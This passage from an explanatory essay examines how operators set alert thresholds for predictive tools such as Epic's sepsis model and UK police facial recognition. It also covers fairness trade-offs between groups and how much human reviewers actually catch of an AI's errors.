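| 14.5% | 5.9 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | −10 |

A net benefit of 7 means that the alarm does as much good as one that caught seven cases per 1,000 stays with no false alerts. Having no alarm has a net benefit of zero, so the alarm is better than none only if catching one case is worth more than about 5.9 false alerts. If catching a case were worth more than about 68 false alerts, Tufts would do better to treat every patient as flagged, which would catch the remaining 399 cases and add 27,072 false alerts.

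Even if a threshold of 25 is better than no alarm, another threshold may be better still. To find the best one, a hospital would run the model without showing alerts to staff, count the cases and false alerts at each threshold, and lower the threshold until catching one more case would add more false alerts than it was willing to accept. On Mass General Brigham's figures, a hospital willing to accept nine false alerts per additional case would choose the higher of the two settings, and one willing to accept 30 would choose the lower. If the score were an accurate probability, the hospital could skip the counting and set the alarm at p. Epic's score is not an accurate probability, and only 14.5% of the patients who scored 25 or more at Tufts developed sepsis.

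### Where the exchange rate comes from

Vickers and his co-authors suggest asking doctors a practical question, such as how many men they would be willing to biopsy to find one aggressive prostate cancer. A hypothetical urologist in their paper answers ten, which means nine needless biopsies per cancer and a threshold probability p of 10%. He thinks nobody with a risk below 5% should have a biopsy, partly because the procedure causes an infection in about 4% of men, and he can't imagine many patients refusing one at a risk above 20%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) likewise argues that the threshold should be chosen on medical rather than statistical grounds.

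Vickers and colleagues acknowledge the obvious criticism that the answer is subjective. They respond by calculating net benefit over the whole range of reasonable answers and plotting it as a *decision curve*. Sometimes one option is best across the range, and then the disagreement doesn't affect the choice.

But sometimes it does. In their example, 100 men have suspicious blood tests and 25 of them have aggressive cancer. Biopsying all of them finds every cancer, with 75 needless biopsies. Using a second blood test to decide whom to biopsy finds 22 cancers, with 50 needless biopsies. The second test misses three cancers and spares 25 men a needless biopsy, or about eight men spared for each cancer missed. A doctor who would accept nine needless biopsies to find one more cancer should ignore the second test, and one who would accept only four should use it, even if they agree on every fact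 about the test. For Epic's model, Dutta and colleagues found a net benefit only at low values of p, where false alerts are given little weight.

The exchange rate also depends on what happens after the alert. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (2019), Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg imagine a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, and a heart attack is as bad as the side effect, the drug is worth giving to people whose heart attack risk is above 10%. If it prevents a fifth, that threshold falls to 5%. Similarly, catching a sepsis case is worth a lot if the alert gets antibiotics to the patient two hours sooner, and almost nothing if the doctor has already ordered them.

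This matters for the figure of 5.9 at Tufts, because Tuttle and colleagues counted all 650 cases as catches whether or not anyone had already suspected sepsis. If doctors had suspected it in half of them, each of the other 325 would have to be worth about 12 false alerts. The evidence is better for the second version than for the first. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

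### Counting alerts instead of patients

A ratio of 5.9 to 1 can understate the work of checking false alerts, because it counts each stay once, however many times the score crosses the threshold, while nurses respond to each alert. If each false alert took a nurse five minutes and each stay produced only one, checking would take about half an hour per case caught. Repeat alerts would add to that time.

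Tuttle and colleagues therefore did a second analysis. For each hour of a patient's stay, starting two hours after admission, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. By this count, only 4% of positive predictions were correct, or 24 false positives for every true one. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

The difference has several causes. A patient without sepsis whose score stays high for ten hours counts as one false alert in the first analysis and about ten in the second. If a patient has a high score on Monday and develops sepsis on Wednesday, the first analysis leaves out Monday's score, while the second counts it as a false alert. The base rate is also lower in the second analysis, because sepsis begins in very few eight-hour periods. The first analysis also makes the model look better than it is, because patients without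 sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, and so had less time to set off a false alert.

At 24 to 1, using the alarm is better than having none only if p is below 4%. This may judge the alarm too harshly, since a warning on Monday about a patient who develops sepsis on Wednesday could still be useful. It also assumes that the software sounds again each time, which depends on how the hospital sets it up. The results from the four health systems were similar, though. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis beginning within the next 12 hours.

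Hospitals often respond by muting the alarm for several hours after it sounds. In Wong and colleagues' simulation, an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the remaining ones were no more likely to be right. At Tufts, a simulated eight-hour mute lowered the AUROC to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues think this is because patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, and the mute then silences the later, correct one. Muting is most dangerous when the nurse has dismissed the first alert as a mistake, because nothing then prompts her to look again, and it does less damage if that alert leads her to watch the patient more closely.

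A more selective approach is to silence alerts that can't help. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization* (2026), a survey of trainee doctors, found that those who considered their hospital's sepsis alerts unhelpful wanted an option to mark a patient as already being treated. They also wanted alerts that didn't interrupt their work.

Alert fatigue can even lead a hospital to act on fewer cases at a lower threshold. Suppose nurses act on 90% of alerts at Mass General Brigham's higher threshold, but only 60% at the lower one because there are so many more. (These response rates are invented.) The hospital would then act on 54% of sepsis cases at the higher threshold and 49% at the lower one, even though the software flags far more of them at the lower one. The net benefit formula doesn't account for this, because it gives every false alert the same weight, no matter how many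 there are. Researchers don't agree on how to measure alert fatigue, so a hospital would have to track its own staff's response rates.

### Why statistics alone can't set the threshold

Hospital managers who leave the threshold to technical experts are also leaving them a value judgement. The philosopher Richard Rudner explained why the choice can't be purely technical in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. That decision involves a value judgement, because how strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a medicine doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a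 hypothesis *inductive risk*.

Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applies the argument to studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in rats. With any given test, a stricter statistical standard produces fewer false alarms about the chemical but misses more real harm. Reducing both errors requires a better test, such as a study with more rats, and a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million. Epic's second version is a better test in this sense, but a hospital still has to choose a threshold for whatever model it has.

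Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, thought that scientists could avoid such judgements. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he imagines a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate children needs to be surer of this than a vet who wants to vaccinate monkeys. Whether the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the answer will be wrong for one of them. Jeffrey concludes that scientists should report the probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide.

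Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 90%, which also requires judging whether the evidence is sufficient. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he admitted that his view faced serious difficulties. Douglas objects on more practical grounds that scientists make many choices before they have anything to report, and that the people who use the results never see those choices. For example, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 seven experts had to settle disputed cases by majority vote.

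Sepsis models have the same problem, because doctors and agencies define sepsis differently. Dutta and colleagues tested the model against three official or widely used definitions and found 5,832, 3,881 or 2,366 cases among the same patients. With the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity for each definition, PPV was 11.4%, 5.9% and 6.8% respectively. Changing the definition of sepsis can therefore double a hospital's false alerts per true alert, even if patient care stays the same.

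Even if Jeffrey is right about scientists, an operator can't use his reply. He leaves the decision to whoever has to act, which for a sepsis alarm is the hospital. The alarm either sounds or stays silent for each patient. Jeffrey similarly notes that someone skating on thin ice can't arrange to fall in only part way.

A hospital could display the scores without any alarm and let nurses interpret them. But each nurse would then need their own threshold, probably chosen in a hurry, and two patients with the same score might get different care depending on who was on duty. The hospital would still be responsible for that arrangement. Leaving the alarm at Epic's suggested 25 is also a choice, and it implies a judgment the hospital may never have considered about how many false alerts to accept for each additional case caught.

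### Who bears each kind of error

Net benefit adds up good and bad effects regardless of who experiences them. This causes little trouble in the prostate example, because the same man risks both a missed cancer and a needless biopsy. He and his doctor can choose an exchange rate that suits him.

A sepsis alarm's two kinds of error affect different people. Missed cases harm patients with sepsis, while false alerts take nurses away from other work and expose other patients to needless treatment. A patient who fears sepsis has good reason to want a low threshold, since she won't have to answer the alerts, but a nurse on a busy ward may want a higher one. If the hospital asks only doctors how many false alerts are worth accepting to catch one more case, the answer will come from people who may see few of the alerts.

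The formula also treats all false alerts as equally bad. If each of the 3,830 false alerts at Tufts took five minutes, together they would take about 320 hours of staff time over 11 weeks, less than one full-time job across three hospitals. If one in ten also led to needless antibiotics, 383 people would receive drugs that could harm them. A hospital could prevent much of the harm from antibiotics without changing the threshold, by having someone examine the patient before anyone prescribes.

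It isn't clear that sepsis alerts increase antibiotic use. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a before-and-after study of Epic's model in one health system, reports that 43.5% of patients received antibiotics once clinicians could see the model's output, compared with an expected 47.0% without it. Deaths in hospital were 1.21%, against an expected 1.82%, but a fall of a third in all hospital deaths seems too large to attribute to one alarm. The study wasn't randomised, and it compared about four months of use with more than a year beforehand. Sepsis was also less common in the later period, so the patients may have been healthier.

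At Tufts, older patients without sepsis triggered false alerts far more often than younger ones.

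## How errors and benefits fall on different groups

In September 2024, British police chiefs learned that the software they used to identify suspects from photographs made more false matches when the picture showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. They raised the match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the change a month later. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes National Police Chiefs' Council documents that explain the reversal. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned any possible match from 56% to 14%, and police forces complained that they were losing leads.

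### The Police National Database

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, often a still from a security camera, and software made by Cognitec returns the custody photographs that look most similar. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, which provides the database.

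A false match harms someone in the database who looks like the suspect in the submitted picture, because police may start to investigate that person while the suspect remains unidentified. The person wrongly matched usually has the same sex and ethnicity as the suspect, so software that confuses Black women's faces mostly puts other Black women at risk.

The government asked the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software. For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The volunteer was in the database for some searches but not for others, where any match was therefore false.

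| | True match found (threshold 0.8) | False match (threshold 0.8) | True match found (threshold 0.9) | False match (threshold 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 99.4% | 9.9% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Black men | 98.9% | 0.4% | 83.0% | 0% |
| Asian women | 99.2% | 3.0% | 96.9% | 0% |
| Asian men | 99.6% | 5.3% | 99.0% | 0% |
| White women | 98.6% | 0.1% | 92.1% | 0% |
| White men | 98.8% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 0% |

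At a threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black woman who wasn't in the database returned someone else about 10% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a white woman. The rate was 5.5% for all Black volunteers but only 0.4% for Black men, so figures by race alone would hide much of the disparity. False matches also occurred in 5.2% of searches for people in their twenties, compared with 0.1% for people over 41.

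At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches, but it missed 17% of the Black men who were in the database and 1% of the Asian men. A missed match benefits a guilty suspect, but it may leave the victim's case without an arrest.

A threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise. The software found 97% of both Black and white volunteers, with false match rates of 0.6% for Black volunteers and 0.0% for white volunteers, and the laboratory judged the remaining differences in false matches not statistically significant. But the test was easier than real police work. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp, and the real database is about a hundred times larger, so each search has far more chances to find a lookalike.

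The laboratory also counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. This makes a small test easier to pass than a large one. If the volunteers were divided by sex, the three main ethnic groups and four age bands, each group would have only about 16 people.

In real use, the burden of false matches also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated who would appear as the top false match, at a threshold of 0.7, if the people in police pictures had a similar demographic mix to the people police arrest. White men would make up 69% of the searches but 29% of the false matches. Asian men would make up 7% of the searches and 27% of the false matches, and Black women 1% and 9%. Because White men would be the largest group among the false matches, simply counting false matches by group would not reveal the bias.

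### Why police reversed the change

Police chiefs accepted that the higher threshold reduced bias but thought it harmed investigations too much. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" had become much less useful. The Home Office also relies on people to catch the software's mistakes. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both check a match and look for other evidence before anyone acts on it. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches.

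Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raised the question of whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. The APCC (2025), the association of the elected officials who oversee police forces, attributed the lack of proven harm to "luck" rather than "design", and criticised the police for not telling the affected communities about known failures. The ICO, the data protection regulator, had not been told either, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Nobody knows how many innocent people the police have questioned because of a false match, and inspectors later found that some officers didn't check matches properly.

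How much the police lost when the share of searches with a result fell from 56% to 14% depends on how many of the lost results were correct. In the laboratory, a threshold of 0.9 found 92% of the people who were in the database and made no false matches. If the higher threshold worked as well for the police, only about 15% of their searches were for someone in the database, and nearly all the lost results were wrong. But security cameras often produce blurred pictures, which lower the scores of true matches too, so forces may have lost many good leads. The two percentages are consistent with either explanation, so police would need to follow up a sample of the lost results to find out which is right.

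The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use. The Home Office does say that the police's setting finds a true match in over 99% of searches where one exists. In the laboratory, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the bias was large.

### The replacement

The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, from Idemia, for a new national face-matching service. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that in the laboratory's tests, the algorithm found every true match and made no false ones for all groups, across a range of thresholds. As of December 2025, the Home Office planned to test it in operation in early 2026.

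In November 2026, the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face comparison software, the inspectors also found that 74% of searches in the year to March 2026 returned a possible match. If that figure is right, the police had probably not gone back to the stricter setting. The government plans a law that would create an independent oversight body, as the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) explains.

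Some of the bias may have been avoidable. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database used version 5.5, from 2020, when version 5.9 was available. Cognitec says the upgrades greatly reduced bias. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but if the claim is true, the outdated software made the police's choice between leads and fairness harder than it needed to be.

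### Why error rates can't all be equal

Better software can close the gap in face matching, which comes from how well the software tells faces apart. Other gaps arise because a condition is more common in one group than another, and these can persist even if the tool works equally well for both.

The reason is a matter of arithmetic. Let b be the base rate in a group, and let the *false positive rate* (FPR) be the share of non-cases that the system flags, which is 1 − specificity. The earlier formula for PPV then gives the ratio of false alerts to true ones:

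(1 − PPV)/PPV = [(1 − b) × FPR] ÷ [b × sensitivity]

Rearranging gives:

FPR = [b/(1 − b)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × sensitivity

Suppose a disease affects 10% of one group and 20% of another, and a hospital wants its alarm to have a PPV of 50% and a sensitivity of 80% in both. The formula gives an FPR of 9% in the first group and 20% in the second. Healthy people in the second group are more than twice as likely to get a false alert, and the hospital can't equalize these rates without making PPV or sensitivity unequal. The only useful exception is an alarm that never gives a false alert, because then PPV is 100% and FPR is zero in both groups.

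Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) used this formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23.5% of white ones. The developer replied that its ratings were about equally reliable for both races, since around 60% of the people rated higher risk did reoffend, whichever race they were. Both claims were correct, and the formula shows how they fit together. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white ones, so with similar PPVs, sensitivity and FPR could not both match.

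Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They started with a score that is *calibrated* in each group, which means that of the people with a score of 30%, 30% turn out to be cases, and likewise for every other score. The average score in a group must then equal its base rate. Suppose the average score among cases, x, is the same in both groups, and so is the average among non-cases, y. Then in each group:

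b × x + (1 − b) × y = b

Rearranging gives y/(1 − x) = b/(1 − b). The left side is the same for both groups, but the right side differs if their base rates differ. This is a contradiction unless prediction is perfect, with x = 1 and y = 0, so that every case scores 100% and every non-case scores zero.

### Sepsis alerts for younger and older patients

The sepsis alarm at Tufts Medicine shows how large these differences can be. The percentages below come from Tuttle and colleagues, who used a threshold of 25 for everyone. The last two rows are calculated from those percentages.

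| | Under 34 | 34 to 69 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 7,647 | 16,485 | 7,808 |
| Base rate | 0.7% | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| Sensitivity | 35% | 59% | 67% |
| Specificity | 99% | 91% | 68% |
| PPV | 23% | 16% | 14% |
| Missed cases | 35 | 183 | 181 |
| False alerts | 60 | 1,430 | 2,340 |

About two-thirds of patients under 34 who developed sepsis had no advance alert, while nearly a third of patients over 69 who didn't develop it had a false alert. With unrounded figures, the formula gives a false positive rate of 0.84% for the younger group and 32.0% for the older group, close to the measured 0.8% and 32.2%.

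The older group's FPR is about 38 times the younger group's. In the formula, the difference in base rates contributes a factor of 10.7, and the differences in PPV and sensitivity contribute about 1.9 each. So even if the hospital made PPV and sensitivity equal across the two groups, older patients without sepsis would still be more than ten times as likely to get a false alert as younger patients without sepsis.

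Base rates explain only part of the gap between age groups. The model's AUROC was 0.87 for patients under 34 but only 0.75 for those over 69, so it is worse at predicting which older patients will develop sepsis. A better model could reduce that part of the problem. Differences in length of stay may also contribute, since groups with longer stays had more time to set off false alerts.

### What it would cost to make each measure equal

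Tufts could make sensitivity equal by lowering the threshold for patients under 34 until the alarm caught 67% of their cases too. That would have caught about 17 more cases in the 11 weeks of the study. Each percentage point of specificity lost would have added 76 false alerts, giving nurses more work and young patients more needless tests. The hospital could also make sensitivity equal by raising the threshold for patients over 69 until the alarm caught only 35% of their cases. This approach, which philosophers call *levelling down*, would have missed 175 more cases of sepsis without helping any young patients.

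Making the false positive rates equal would be an even worse tradeoff. Raising the younger group's rate to 32% would add about 2,400 false alerts and catch at most 35 more cases, or at least 68 false alerts per extra case. Cutting the older group's rate to 0.8% would probably make the alarm miss most of the 369 cases it now catches in that group.

With equal PPV, an alert would be equally likely to be right whatever the patient's age, so nurses would have no reason to take some patients' alerts less seriously. The hospital could equalize PPV by raising the threshold for older patients until 23% of their alerts were correct, but then more older patients with sepsis would get no warning. Lowering the threshold for younger patients instead would avoid this but cause more false alerts among them.

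The hospital could also equalize none of the three and instead set each age group's threshold so that catching one more case adds the same number of false alerts in both groups. This gives the greatest net benefit overall and gives a young patient's sepsis the same weight as an old patient's. It seems the most sensible rule for sepsis, where most false alerts do little harm. It would be harder to defend if each false alert led to a serious intrusion, because the group with the higher base rate would face most of them.

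Doctors already take age into account in many decisions, so separate thresholds for older and younger patients are not very controversial. The police could use a higher threshold for Black women than for white men, but an officer would first have to classify the face in the picture by race and sex. Discrimination law may not allow the police to treat people differently because of their race, even to make the results more equal.

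### When the tool predicts the wrong thing

All these calculations assume that the records correctly identify the cases. Tuttle and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered antibiotics and a test for infection, and the patient's condition had worsened. If doctors were slower to suspect infection in one group, some of its cases would be missing from the data, so the group's base rate would look too low and the alarm would look more accurate than it was. There is no evidence that this happened at Tufts, but a similar problem affected another widely used medical algorithm.

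Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software that American hospitals used to choose patients with complex illnesses for extra care, such as a dedicated nurse. The software automatically put forward patients with the highest 3% of risk scores. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same help.

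The software used a patient's predicted cost of care as a stand-in for how ill they would be. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The score therefore understated how ill Black patients were relative to white patients, and an operator that checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have missed this.

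The researchers estimated that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the developer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. Among patients with the same score, the new version cut the excess of chronic conditions in Black patients by 84%.

Some white patients would lose their places under the new version, because places were limited. But the programme was meant for the people who needed it most, and these patients had ranked highly only because the health system had spent more on them. They have a much weaker complaint than an older patient whose sepsis goes unnoticed because a hospital wanted equal error rates. Records of illness also depend on who gets to see a doctor, so choosing illness as the target doesn't fully solve the problem.

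### Are unequal error rates unfair?

The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that most of these measures don't have to be equal across groups for a prediction to be fair. He imagines people in two rooms who each hold a coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. It seems perfectly fair, because it ignores the rooms and nobody could make better predictions.

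Now suppose there are 100 people in each room. (These numbers are invented.) In room A, 80 people have coins with an 80% chance of heads and 20 have coins with a 20% chance. In room B the numbers are the other way round. On average, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Flips that land heads | 68 | 32 |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 94% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 6% |

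Among people whose coins land tails, those in room A are more than eight times as likely to have had a wrong prediction as those in room B. Yet it is hard to see any fault in the algorithm. With other mixtures of coins, positive predictive value would also differ between the rooms. Hedden concludes that none of the usual statistical criteria is necessary for fairness, with the possible exception of calibration within groups.

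*People Are Not Coins* (2022), by Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, replies that the example leaves out what makes real predictions troubling. The label on a coin describes that coin alone, whereas a sepsis or reoffending score comes from data about other people who seem similar, so people are judged partly by what others did. Viganò and colleagues think this difference matters morally, and that equal error rates could still be necessary for such scores.

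This reply shows that Hedden's argument may not cover most real systems, but it doesn't show that fairness requires equal error rates in those systems. If the problem is that people are judged by others' records, it isn't obvious why equalising error rates across groups would fix it. A person wrongly flagged because of other people's behaviour can still object to that, however often the system wrongly flags people in another group.

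Deborah Hellman (2020) offers a different defence in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*. She points out that PPV is relevant to what we should believe about someone who has been flagged, while error rates are more relevant to what we should do. An operator chooses how to balance the harm of false alerts against the harm of missed cases. If that balance differs between two groups, this suggests unfairness but doesn't prove it. Her argument fits Hedden's example better than it may seem, because he is discussing whether the predictions are fair. If the people predicted to flip heads were then locked up, those in room A could object to the policy even if they accepted every prediction.

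Hedden's argument also does little to defend the police's use of Cognitec's software. The algorithm in his example reads every label correctly, but Cognitec's software reads some faces much less accurately than others. A Black woman who is wrongly matched is no more likely to be the suspect than a white woman who is not, so no real difference in risk justifies the difference in errors.

### Which conflicts a better tool can remove

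One way to sort these cases is by whether a gap would remain if the tool measured each person's true risk. The gap in face matching would disappear, as it did in the laboratory test of Idemia's algorithm. Much of the gap in Obermeyer's case would also disappear, because the tool would measure need instead of spending. But some of the gap between older and younger sepsis patients would remain, because older people are more likely to develop sepsis and even the best estimate of risk can't show for certain who will.

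Looking first for the part of the conflict that better software can remove is worthwhile, but fixing one gap can open another, as Amsterdam found when it tried to build a fair model for checking welfare applications. Better tools also take time. More than two years passed between the briefing to police chiefs and the inspectors' report in November 2026. Until software removes a conflict, someone still has to decide how to handle it, and the police chose to have more leads.

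A remaining gap in errors between groups is easier to accept if the group with more errors also gets most of the benefit. At Tufts, patients over 69 had 61% of the false alerts but also 57% of the cases caught. In the police database, a lower threshold produces leads that could help victims of every race, but the additional false matches fall mainly on Asian people and Black women whose photographs happen to be in the database.

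## How much to leave to human reviewers

In early 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. Software had matched his custody photograph to security footage of the burglar. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that police held him for almost ten hours. Thames Valley Police said that officers had compared the pictures themselves before deciding to arrest him. Choudhury says the man in the footage looked ten years younger, with a bigger nose and no beard.

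According to the Home Office's *Summary*, the police were confident that their training and procedures, which include checks like this one, protected the public from the software's known bias. Whether they were right depends on how many of the software's errors the reviewers catch.

### Three ways to divide the work

Suppose a clinic uses AI to handle requests for repeat prescriptions. In the most cautious arrangement, the AI only advises, and a doctor approves or refuses each request. She may notice something the software missed, she can explain her decision to the patient, and she is answerable for it. But at two minutes each, 1,000 requests would take about 33 hours of doctors' time, and patients would have to wait. Sepsis alarms, Penda's AI Consult and police face searches also advise a person, who makes the decision.

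The clinic could instead let the AI renew each prescription after, say, two hours unless a doctor cancels it. Patients get their medicine sooner, and doctors can concentrate on the doubtful requests. But doing nothing counts as approval, so if the doctor is too busy to look, every request goes through, and the records may not show whether she checked.

If the AI acts alone, patients can get a renewal at any hour, including in places with no doctor, and each extra request costs very little. But nobody sees an error before it reaches the patient. The clinic can check a sample of decisions afterwards and may find a pattern of errors, but too late for the patients already affected. A patient who wants an explanation has to ask an organisation, because no individual made the decision.

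The amount of human review in practice may differ from the official policy. For example, a doctor who approves every recommendation within three seconds is in effect letting the AI act alone.

### Why a reviewer may add little

Suppose the AI is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer catches a share c of those errors, but also wrongly overrules a share w of the correct outputs. The final error rate is:

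e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

Human review reduces errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × w, where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and w is the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrules. In an invented example, a clinic's reviewer catches half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrules 2% of its correct outputs. If the AI is wrong in 200 cases out of 1,000, she removes 100 errors and adds 16. If it is wrong in only 20, she removes 10 and adds about 20, so the clinic would make fewer errors without her. Review may still be worthwhile if the errors she removes are much worse than the ones she adds, as when she prevents a dangerous drug interaction but delays a few harmless renewals.

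Reviewers may also catch far fewer than half. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or other evidence contradicts it. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each scan came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The researchers had made 12 of these ratings wrong.

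| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists made mistakes more than half the time when the suggestion they were given was wrong. No patients depended on their answers in this laboratory test, so radiologists may be more careful at work. But about a quarter of the suggestions in the test were wrong, and a good AI system would make fewer errors, so its users would have much less reason to doubt it.

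Training doesn't seem to fully protect doctors from being misled by wrong AI advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Those who received sound advice scored 85% on average, and those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73%. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the effect without removing it.

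Showing reviewers the AI's reasons may not help much either. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points. Adding images that highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model made no clear difference.

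Rare errors are also hard to spot. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer to a hospital's normal screening work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same scans in a session where half showed cancer, they missed only 12%. Someone checking an AI that is right 99 times out of 100 faces a similar problem, so an operator that improves its AI may make its reviewers less effective. Time pressure adds to the problem. A nurse with 240 alerts to check in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each, even if she does nothing else, and alert fatigue may lead her to spend less.

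The last difficulty is that the reviewer may have no information beyond what the AI used. The police software had picked Choudhury out because his face resembled the burglar's, so an officer's agreement that they looked alike added very little. Reviewers also make many mistakes. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) found that passport officers choosing from the software's suggested matches were wrong about half the time, no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better. Evidence of where Choudhury had been would have been much more useful than a second look at his face, but the police took him into custody even though he offered proof that he had attended work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary.

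Some of these problems have remedies. A hospital can ask radiologists to record their own opinion before they see the AI's, and a police force can require evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face before an arrest. Both remedies take time, so operators lose some of the speed that made the AI attractive.

### The inspection of British police searches

In November 2026, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, reported on police use of retrospective facial recognition (RFR), meaning face searches of stored images. Bot Mutiny quotes its finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Intelligence here means a lead that officers must investigate before arresting anyone. Some investigators also acted on possible matches without enough supporting enquiries. In a small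 number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action.

The inspectors found problems at the start of the process too. Some users had submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. Forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which exposes more people to false matches. Choudhury's photograph was in the database because police had wrongly arrested him once before, in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out.

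CaraComp cites the inspectorate's figure of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026. If 74% of them returned a possible match, officers had about 590 results a day to check. Police didn't always record their searches, so nobody can say how often the checks failed, and "a small number of cases" may partly reflect what the inspectors were able to see.

The data protection regulator had reached similar conclusions in August. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the regulator found compliance "inconsistent overall" and asked forces to make sure staff understood their roles. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said police remained committed to using the technology ethically and proportionately.

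These findings weaken the police's case for the lower match threshold, which relied on officers catching the extra false matches. But if an investigator doesn't know that a match is only a lead, police forces could correct that mistake through better instruction with little downside for anyone, so it isn't a dilemma.

### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

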